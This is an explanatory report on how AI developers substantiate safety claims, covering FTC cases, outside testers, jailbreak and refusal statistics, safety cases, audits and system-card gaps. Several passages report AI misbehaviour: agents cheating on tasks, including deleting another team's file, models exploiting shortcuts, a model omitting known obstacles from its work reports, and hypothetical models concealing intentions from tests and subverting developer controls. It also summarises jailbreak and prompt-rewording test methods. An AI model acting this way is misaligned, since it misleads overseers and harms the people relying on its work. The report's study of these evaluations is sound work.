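Suppose that two years after release, the FTC asks Model M's developer to justify its 99% claim. By then the developer may have retired the model, and the engineer who ran the test may have left. Under *Pfizer*, the developer has to show from its records what evidence it had when it made the claim, so a good test that nobody documented may do little to support it. The FTC's 2024 settlement with a facial recognition company lists what such a record should contain.

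### The IntelliVision order

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software for home security systems. According to the FTC, it advertised that the software had zero gender or racial bias, that a photo or video could not trick it, and that it had learned from millions of faces. The agency alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for the first two claims. It also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

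The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless the company "possesses and relies upon competent and reliable testing." As in the FTC's traditional standard for health claims, this means objective testing by qualified people, using methods that experts accept. The company must also document every test. The order binds only IntelliVision, but each requirement has an equivalent for a language model.

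| What IntelliVision must record | Equivalent for Model M |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every run of the prompts, including failed and abandoned runs, with the exact model version |
| Method | Standing instructions to the model, sampling settings such as temperature, safeguards switched on, and the grader's version and rubric |
| Source and number of images | Source and number of prompts (500) |
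| Source and number of different people in the images | Source and number of separate requests (50) |
| Techniques used to modify the images | How the developer reworded each request |
| Whether the tests checked for a live person | Whether the prompts included jailbreaks |
| Demographic and skin-tone information | Language and category of harm for each request |
| Anything that supports, explains, qualifies or contradicts the results | Human checks of the grades, excluded answers, less favorable tests and reports of jailbreaks |

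The order calls for the number of people as well as the number of images. Variants of one face provide less information than different faces do, and Model M's developer has the same reason to record both its 500 prompts and the 50 requests they are based on.

Developers need to record why they excluded any result. Suppose a developer sent 520 prompts, but the server timed out on 20 of them. Dropping those 20 leaves 495 refusals in 500, or 99%. That is fair if the timeouts were random, but a long harmful answer is more likely to time out than a short refusal. If all 20 missing answers were harmful, the refusal rate was 95.2% (495 of 520). Nobody could investigate this later without a log of the failed runs.

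Tests of agents need a fuller record. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) and the budget of time, retries and tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). In one cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute improved performance by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Testers should also keep full transcripts. A first pass suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When human reviewers excluded successes in which the model exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

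IntelliVision must keep the evidence for and against a claim for five years after it last makes the claim. A developer that leaves its system card online is arguably still making the claims in it, so under a similar rule the five years might not start until it takes the card down. The developer should keep the model's answers as well as the scores, because a model can answer the same prompt differently when the test is rerun.

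The FTC also allows IntelliVision to rely on tests by other people. If the company cannot reasonably obtain the full documentation of those tests, it must keep whatever it can get. A company that hires an outside tester must therefore still keep a record.

### Evolv's "fully independent" report

The FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies deceptively advertised its AI-powered security scanners as able to detect all weapons. It also alleged that one scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at school.

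A second charge concerned Evolv's evidence. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party." The FTC alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped the center design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences.

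Evolv settled with the FTC under an order that prohibits it from misrepresenting its tests or their results and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company maintained that the FTC had not challenged the core efficacy of its products. That is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the scanner failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, but no court ruled on the allegation.

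The case shows that "independent" is itself an objective claim that needs a reasonable basis. A developer can legitimately help an outside tester, for example by explaining how its filters work or correcting a factual error in a draft. But readers need to know about that help to judge the result. They should ask five questions about any outside test:

- Who chose the tester and designed the test?
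- Who paid, and what else could the tester gain or lose?
- What could the tester examine, and for how long?
- Who could edit the report?
- Who could decide whether to publish it, especially if the results were bad?

### How outside testers worked in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have published the terms of some of their work, as has Apollo Research. METR (2026) describes a short examination of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The other three arrangements in the table place testers inside the developer. Their terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded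 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Tester and subject | Time and access | Developer's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of API access, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| METR, pace of research at Anthropic | About 11 weeks, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, about 15 interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
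| Apollo Research, alignment of OpenAI's models | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

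Access to internal documents can reveal things that testing a model cannot. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

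Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgment and independence.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, although Transluce can report what it asked for and send its full findings to a board oversight committee. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes criticism that the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's chief executive had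 offered outsiders "employee level" access.

Government testers also depend on what developers give them. When the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, it tested the jailbreak on harmful requests that OpenAI had supplied. In other exercises, according to OpenAI, the institute tested with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off and internet access on. Those settings help measure what a model can do, but the results do not describe the product customers use.

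The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both bodies, and that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

METR and Transluce took no payment from the developers for the work in the table, but a tester can have other ties to a company. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1, a standard for outside testers, because its employment question covers current work for the developer but not recent jobs or pending offers. METR could answer "No" to that question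 even though one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment. METR disclosed the discussions itself, so the example shows a gap in the standard's checklist.

Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason to avoid offending the developer. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. But even a completely independent tester can run a poor test. An outside firm that reran Model M's 500 prompts with the same automated grader would probably repeat the grader's mistakes and get the same 99%.

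### Gray Swan's public measurements

Some testers work outside the developer. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and, by the company's account, publish every result. That policy would prevent them from showing only a model's best score.

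| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, success per attempt | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons, success per attempt | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The jailbreak figures are for single attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying would be more likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 51%.

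The cheating test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. The score is an average over the scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% therefore means little, but the gap between 0.8% and the worst result, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, matters a great deal.

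Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents readers from judging how realistic the questions are. As a security firm, it could gain business if companies decide that models need more protection, and could lose business if it offends a developer that might hire it. It also appears to have graded a model of its own, since its list of updates mentions results for one labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet." The same list mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating test. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, but a buyer comparing Meta's models with others should find out what Meta contributed.

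A developer can use results like these only for claims it makes after receiving them, and only if it knows enough about how Gray Swan got them. It should also keep any unfavorable result in its file.

### Safety cases

A file can contain good tests without explaining why they support the claim. A safety case is a structured argument that does this, by breaking the main claim into smaller ones and linking each to evidence. Engineers have long used safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four:

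- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not cause models to attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the developer could detect the reasoning.

Each uncertain assumption weakens a safety case. The claim about Model M's refusal rate assumes that the prompts are a fair sample, the grades are right, the released model matches the tested one, and the calculation is correct. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

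Separate pieces of evidence can also mislead for the same reason. A model that recognizes tests and conceals its intentions could both pass Apollo's strong tests and avoid suspicion during internal use. Two of the four claims would then seem well supported, though both could be false.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and may overlook a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the team to argue that the claim is false, and keeping the objections and its answers in the file.

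### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train models. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses all five questions about outside testers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor writes and signs the report, which must disclose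 its methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a copy with appropriate redactions, and must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass easily. The audit may reach a little further, since it covers compliance with a whole section of the act, including that section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

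The audit would still not cover most of what the hospital wants to know. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a clean audit would provide almost no evidence about how Model M answers a suicidal patient.

### Model M's finished claim and file

Suppose that, before release, people regrade Model M's 500 answers and find that eight gave harmful help. Five of the eight failures were wordings of one self-harm request, two were wordings of another request, and one came from a third. After allowing for the repeated wordings, the developer calculates a 95% interval of 0.5% to 5.4% for the failure rate. It could then replace its two original sentences with this:

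> We sent Model M 1.0 50 harmful requests in English, each in ten wordings. It gave harmful help in 8 of 500 answers (1.6%), and 5 of those 8 came from different wordings of one request about self-harm. On similar requests, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. We also tried 40 public jailbreaks once on each of 50 harmful requests. The model gave harmful help in 20 of these 2,000 attempts, on 12 different requests. We did not test repeated tries or attacks designed for Model M. Our staff wrote the requests, and people graded the answers. All tests used single messages in our chat app, with its normal filters on. We did not test long conversations, other languages or versions that customers have trained further. No outside organization has checked these results.

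Each part of the claim needs something in the file to support it.

| Part of the claim | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| "Model M 1.0" | A stored copy of the tested model, and a partial rerun on the released version |
| "50 harmful requests," "ten wordings" | All 500 prompts, who wrote them, how they chose them, and the date they fixed the set |
| "8 of 500 answers" | The answers, the rubric, every reader's grades and the automated grades |
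| "as high as 5.4%" | The calculation, including the allowance for repeated wordings |
| "20 obtained harmful help" | The 40 jailbreaks and their sources, all 2,000 answers, and a definition of success written before the test |
| "single messages in our chat app, with its normal filters on" | The settings, and a log of every run, including failures and exclusions |
| "No outside organization has checked these results" | Correspondence with any testers the developer approached |

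The file should also hold dated copies of the card and any sales material that repeats the claim, the name of the person who approved the claim, and all evidence against it. The developer should keep adding to the file after release, for instance when a customer complains or a researcher reports a new jailbreak.

A salesperson who wants one line for a presentation could write that Model M gave harmful help in 8 of 500 answers to plain requests in English. The hospital would probably find that less impressive than 99%. But from the full claim, it would learn that the model gave harmful help for half the wordings of one request about self-harm, and it could test more such requests before letting patients use the model.

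## Where published system cards fall short

Real system cards contain much of the information in Model M's rewritten claim. But the details are deep inside long documents, and a busy purchasing manager will probably read only the summary.

### Six summary statements

The table lists six statements about refusals and jailbreaks from OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries and launch material. For each one, it shows what a reader learns from the statement alone and what the reader would have to look for elsewhere.

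| Developer and model | Statement | What it tells the reader | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | It "refuses 91.5% of requests" in a set of cyber jailbreak tests | The rate, and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Number and source of prompts, the attacks, the number of tries |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | It is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | The older model it beat, and that outsiders did some of the testing | The size of the improvement, the attackers |
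| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted by Mowshowitz | OpenAI adjusted refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" | An unfavorable result and the response to it | How large the regressions were, and how much of them remains |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | It had "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests" | The result covers single requests only | The rate, the prompts, the grader |
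| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | Its performance is "comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6" | The older model, and that one group of tests had changed | The rates, and whether both models took the new tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Its safeguards are "designed to block" the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's | What the safeguards are for, and one exception | How often they work |

None of the six includes a margin of error or the grader's error rate. For the 91.5%, the missing margin matters much less than the missing description of the attacker. Even if OpenAI used only 200 independent prompts, the true rate would plausibly lie between 87% and 95%, far above the older model's 59%. But if the remaining 8.5% is the chance that any single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. If it is the share of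 requests that got through after many tries each, the safeguard is far stronger. OpenAI also gave the figure while describing improvements to the model itself, only one of several layers of protection, so it may understate how well the whole product resists attack.

OpenAI bases its claim of "significantly more robust" on "offline tests" and a program of internal and external "testing and remediation," so substantiating the claim requires at least those results. Remediation is a good reason to trust the product more, but it complicates the measurement, because once a developer has fixed the weaknesses its testers found, it needs new attacks to compare the fixed model with the old one.

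Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 is vague about the rate, but it does cover harmless requests, as a claim about refusals must. Anthropic writes that the model has "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model." A reader could take "any recent model" to include OpenAI's and Google's. To support that reading, Anthropic would need results for its rivals' models on the same requests.

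The Sonnet 5 card describes the model's results on tracking and surveillance tests as "comparable" to Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic had updated these tests to keep up with new threats, which is good practice, but the comparison is sound only if Sonnet 4.6 also took the updated tests.

"Designed to block" describes an intention, which Anthropic could prove with its design documents alone. Many readers would take it to mean that the safeguards do block these exchanges, so the company also needs test results. The exception for finding vulnerabilities in source code is useful, though, because a customer who sees Fable 5.1 do this knows that the safeguards have not failed.

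A system card's length is at best a rough guide to its usefulness, though critics sometimes judge cards by how much they contain. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" because it lacked much of what Anthropic's cards include. But a long card can still say little about a particular risk. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about two pages on jailbreaks and more than 25 on how well people can monitor the model. A hospital worried about patients talking the model out of its safeguards might learn more from two extra pages on jailbreaks than from the whole existing card.

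### Corrections and unfavorable results

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, revised it six days later, and listed the changes in a public log. The company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how one test, which gives the model a planted opportunity to misbehave, related to that training. It also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." A log like this lets a customer work out what the developer was claiming on the day of a purchase. It also stops the developer from quietly replacing an unsupported statement, though it does not excuse the original. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log.

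The GPT-6.2 card also puts bad news near the front. The highlights Mowshowitz lists include the weaker jailbreak resistance and a greater tendency to omit known obstacles from reports on finished work. OpenAI concluded that both new models reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. It also judged Astra to be its first released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this. The praise is deserved, although calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its power. Weaker jailbreak resistance doesn't appeal to customers, so reporting it is stronger evidence of candor.

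Mowshowitz is more critical of the claim that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so alignment could have declined even though scores stayed about the same. This is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show whether alignment declined or by how much.

In its document on the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran capability tests at the highest reasoning settings, to find an upper bound, and safety tests at low settings. Readers can therefore tell which results apply to ordinary conversations and which to use by a determined expert. The update also included, for the first time, tests of how the model behaves with users under 18.

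Outside testers can add detail that a summary omits. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization SecureBio describes testing several configurations of one checkpoint. One had the full production safeguards, one had the separate biological filters turned off, and one had no biological safeguards. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, while every variant with production safeguards refused them.

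A card that reported only the production result would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned that one layer provided nearly all the protection on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. This shows that the change worked on those requests, but finding out whether it fixed the general weakness would require testing new requests of the same kind.

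Such work also gets little time. SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later, received the updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its summary on December 2. A hospital that chose the model within two weeks of its release could not have read that summary.

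### Testing 56 claims from two cards

An outside reader who wants to check a system card has to find out which of its claims can be tested. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tried this with the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, looking at mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software picked out 178 candidate statements. Three researchers then independently decided which were claims about the model, and they kept 56.

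The researchers judged that an outsider could test 29 of the 56 claims in the two system cards by sending the model prompts. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behavior or a testing process that outsiders could not observe or repeat, and six concerned a single component, such as a filter. No prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the last three. Outsiders could use prompts to test 20 of the 31 claims about Claude, but only 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5.

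A claim that outsiders cannot test may still be well supported. For example, a developer's training records can prove that it trained a model on a certain kind of data. So the 27 claims may be substantiated, but a hospital would have to take them on trust or rely on an auditor with inside access.

The researchers then looked for existing tests of the 29 claims. They took 97 of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and checked whether any request on the same subject as a claim actually tested that claim. Only 17 of the 29 claims had at least one suitable request. Other benchmarks might cover some of the remaining 12, but readers should not assume that a self-harm benchmark tests every claim a developer makes about self-harm.

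A suitable request is not enough to test a claim if refusal is the wrong response to look for. For example, one card stated that models would "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts," so a harmful answer would support the claim rather than contradict it. The researchers found 11 claims that a harmful answer would contradict, and nine of these had a suitable request.

Claude refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then used software to reword the requests. It swapped words for near-synonyms, added or removed adjectives and adverbs, switched between first and third person, paraphrased whole sentences, and replaced one social group with another. These changes are much milder than a jailbreak, and the software made them without access to the models' responses. The researchers sent the resulting 1,836 new prompts to both models.

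Three AI graders, deciding by majority vote, flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request and complied with a reworded one, but people confirmed only 19 of them.

Most of the false alarms came from the rewording. In 159 of the 312 cases, the new prompt no longer had the harmful purpose of the original, so the model was right to answer it. The researchers had checked 150 of the reworded prompts and found that 89% kept their harmful purpose, but among the flagged cases only 28% did. The share is lower there because the model tends to answer requests that the rewording has accidentally made harmless, and the graders count those answers as failures. A developer would therefore make a serious mistake if it validated a random sample of its prompts and then trusted the flagged failures.

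In the cases where the purpose was still harmful or unclear, the researchers judged that the model had complied in 19 and had not really complied in 94. In the rest, it was unclear whether the model had complied, or the researchers disagreed. The true number of failures could be higher than 19, because nobody reviewed the answers that the graders had passed.

### How two answers contradicted five claims

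Moshood and colleagues report that the confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine refusal claims they could test. Breaking their results down by subject makes this look less alarming.

| Model and subject | Claims found | Testable by prompts | Refusal claims tested | Refusal claims contradicted | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mental health and self-harm | 21 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
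| Claude Opus 4.8, harmful and violent content | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fairness and bias | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 25 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness and bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers matched each claim only with requests in its own subject, so one answer from Claude accounts for all four contradicted claims about mental health and self-harm. Claude gave that answer to one of 474 reworded prompts on the subject. Another answer accounts for the contradicted claim about fairness.

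One answer in 474 disproves a claim that the model never gives such an answer, but it is compatible with a claim that the model refuses 99% of the time. Across both models, people confirmed failures on 19 of 3,417 rewordings of requests that the model had originally refused, or about 0.6%. The study is therefore better evidence that developers should state rates than that their models are unsafe.

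Counting contradicted claims also rewards developers for claiming less. Four of GPT-5.5's confirmed failures concerned fairness and bias, but they did not contradict any claims because the researchers had found none on that subject in its card. Six of Claude's eight failures came from requests that did not match either of the tested claims about harmful and violent content. A developer could avoid having its refusal claims contradicted by deleting them, however badly its model behaved.

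The three researchers also agreed least on the judgments that matter most here. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.91 for identifying claims but 0.46 for deciding whether a harmful answer would contradict a claim and 0.56 for confirming the failures. The researchers published these figures, and they described the three uncontradicted claims as having no observed counterexample instead of calling them verified. Developers could adopt both practices.

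### A sentence about a bias benchmark

The contradicted fairness claim came from a passage about BBQ, a benchmark that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes "abstains on questions it has enough information to answer correctly" and that this "reduces informativeness but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs."

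The researchers treated the last part as a claim that Claude does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. They paired it with a request for the most offensive slurs to use against Black people, which Claude refused. When they reworded the request to ask what slurs "will be used against" Asian American people, Claude listed some, suggesting that the list could help with education or content moderation, and did so again in all four repeats.

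Anthropic would have a strong defense against this reading. In the original sentence, abstaining is what "does not produce" stereotyped outputs, and a model that declines to answer a multiple-choice question has not stereotyped anyone. Few people reading bias benchmark results would take half a sentence as a promise about slurs. The reworded request is also more ambiguous than the original, since a moderator might well need to know which slurs to expect.

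If a salesperson copied Anthropic's phrase "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" onto a slide for a hospital, the hospital could not tell that the phrase referred to abstaining on a benchmark. Anthropic could prevent this by writing that abstaining on BBQ questions did not add to the model's bias score, if that is what it measured.

Without the BBQ claim, the study's result would be five of eight. Its method is more valuable than either fraction because a hospital's technical staff could apply it by listing a card's claims, noting which tests bear on each, and asking the developer about any that no test covers.

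Khuu and colleagues took a related approach to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. According to Moshood and colleagues, Khuu's team identified 74 claims and traced them to 22 implicit requirements, using diagrams that connect claims to their evidence. This exposed gaps in both the evidence and the requirements. Gaps in the requirements are easy to overlook. For example, Model M's 99% implies that the model should refuse harmful requests, but the card sets no minimum, so a reader cannot tell whether the developer considers 99% good enough. Khuu and colleagues did not test GPT-5, so their diagrams could show that the card lacked evidence for a claim but not that the claim was wrong.

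### Cards for models that anyone can download

Documentation may be weakest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the hosting platform Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 376 of the cards had safety-specific fields.

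A card can have a field about safety but contain little evidence that the model is safe. The researchers partly measured the content by searching for keywords, and a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a test. They found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content," without explaining how the model was tested, what failures occurred or what kinds of attack weakened its safeguards.

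The reasonable-basis rule would do little about this, because a warning that a model might be harmful is not a claim that it is safe. A hospital that finds no safety claim could at least infer that it must do all the testing itself.

Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's number of downloads and the amount of safety-related language in its card. The developer did predict the amount, and Meta and Google tended to write more than Alibaba's Qwen team. This weakens the theory that sellers will publish safety information because buyers want it, at least for free products. However, keyword counts are a crude measure, and popular models may have better evidence in reports that their cards do not repeat.

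System cards for open-weight models also tend to leave out where a model's behavior came from. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, or start from another company's weights. If the card does not name the earlier model, a customer cannot tell whether the earlier model's refusals carried over or whether the new developer tested them. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the earlier models, describe how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and report safety tests. They note that the EU and California disclosure laws mainly cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which leaves out many of the models people download.

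An older comparison, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), found a similar imbalance. It drew up 43 requirements from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and existing cards, and checked ten model cards against them. All ten explained the model's data, training or measured performance, but they rarely described protections against attack, measures to prevent harm, or privacy safeguards. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten, so typical cards may be worse. The sample is too small to show how much worse, and the cards came from Hugging Face and are much shorter than the leading developers' system cards.

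### When the law prevents the test

Developers in the United States cannot legally test whether an image generator would refuse to create sexual abuse imagery of children by trying to generate it, because creating such imagery is a crime even for research. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that developers either test substitute concepts or avoid this testing. The hotlines that collect reports of abuse can hold the material but cannot assess what a model would generate. Law enforcement agencies have the authority to make that assessment but may lack the money or expertise.

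Cleaning the training data is not enough either. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses. The models could produce blond people in glasses, although no training picture showed both. An image generator might similarly produce an unlawful image by combining things it learned from lawful ones. A developer that removed every known abusive image from its data could truthfully say so, but it would not have a reasonable basis for claiming that its model cannot produce one.

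The law therefore explains why a card has no direct test result, but not why it fails to mention whether the developer filtered its data, whether it did any testing, or which substitute concepts it tested. Kale and colleagues found that developers typically describe their protections only at a high level. The researchers want lawmakers to require disclosure about data filtering and to create a secure way for approved institutions to test models.

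### Which omissions secrecy can justify

Developers have other legitimate reasons to withhold information. A full account of a successful jailbreak would help other attackers, and a model's answer about a pathogen may itself be dangerous. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic argued that some of the evidence METR had seen would help rival developers move faster. Outside testers may also not have finished their work by the release date.

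The table compares these reasons with the details that a reader needs in order to judge a refusal or jailbreak claim.

| Missing detail | Possible reason to withhold it | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompts | They contain hazardous information, or later models might train on them | The subjects, languages and a few harmless examples |
| Number and source of the prompts | Some may come from confidential conversations | The number of prompts and of separate requests, and the type of source |
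| Margin of error | None | The interval and how the developer calculated it |
| Grader's accuracy | None | Error rates from a human check |
| The attacker | The method would help other attackers | The attacker's skill, access, time and number of tries |
| Version tested | Exact filter settings might help attackers | The version, the date and which safeguards were on |
| Outside testing | The tester has not finished, or a contract restricts the details | Who is testing, what they are testing and who can edit the report |
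| Contrary results | The developer has not yet fixed the weakness | That there is a weakness, and how serious it is |

OpenAI has shown that a developer can describe its test sample while keeping the questions secret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's account of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. According to the card, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. These details reveal none of the findings but let readers see how small the test is. If each result were one yes-or-no question, a model that got about half of them right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Bio-Probe measures a capability, but a developer could describe a refusal test in the same way.

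Release schedules are a weaker excuse than security. If outside testing is unfinished on launch day, the system card can say so, but the schedule does not justify publishing a claim that depends on the results. To claim that GPT-6.2 Astra refused screening-evasion requests even without its filters, OpenAI would have needed SecureBio's second round of results or equivalent tests of its own.

An unfixed weakness is the hardest omission to judge. Suppose Model M's developer learns of a reliable jailbreak a week before release and needs a month to block it. Publishing the method would put people at risk, and even announcing that a method exists could encourage attackers to look for it. The developer could reasonably withhold both until the fix is ready, but it would have to remove the claim that the model "is robust to jailbreaks" from the card before release.

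## What happens when a safety claim lacks proof

If Model M's developer leaves "is robust to jailbreaks" in its system card, supported only by a list of public attacks, nobody can be sure how a court would treat the claim. No court or agency appears to have decided whether the claims in a leading AI model's system card had a reasonable basis. The closest precedents are the FTC's cases against Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv, which sold narrower products and all settled. But the largest developers now face investigations and lawsuits over their public statements about safety.

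### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer-protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency had disclosed the investigation two weeks earlier and declined to say more. Axios reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

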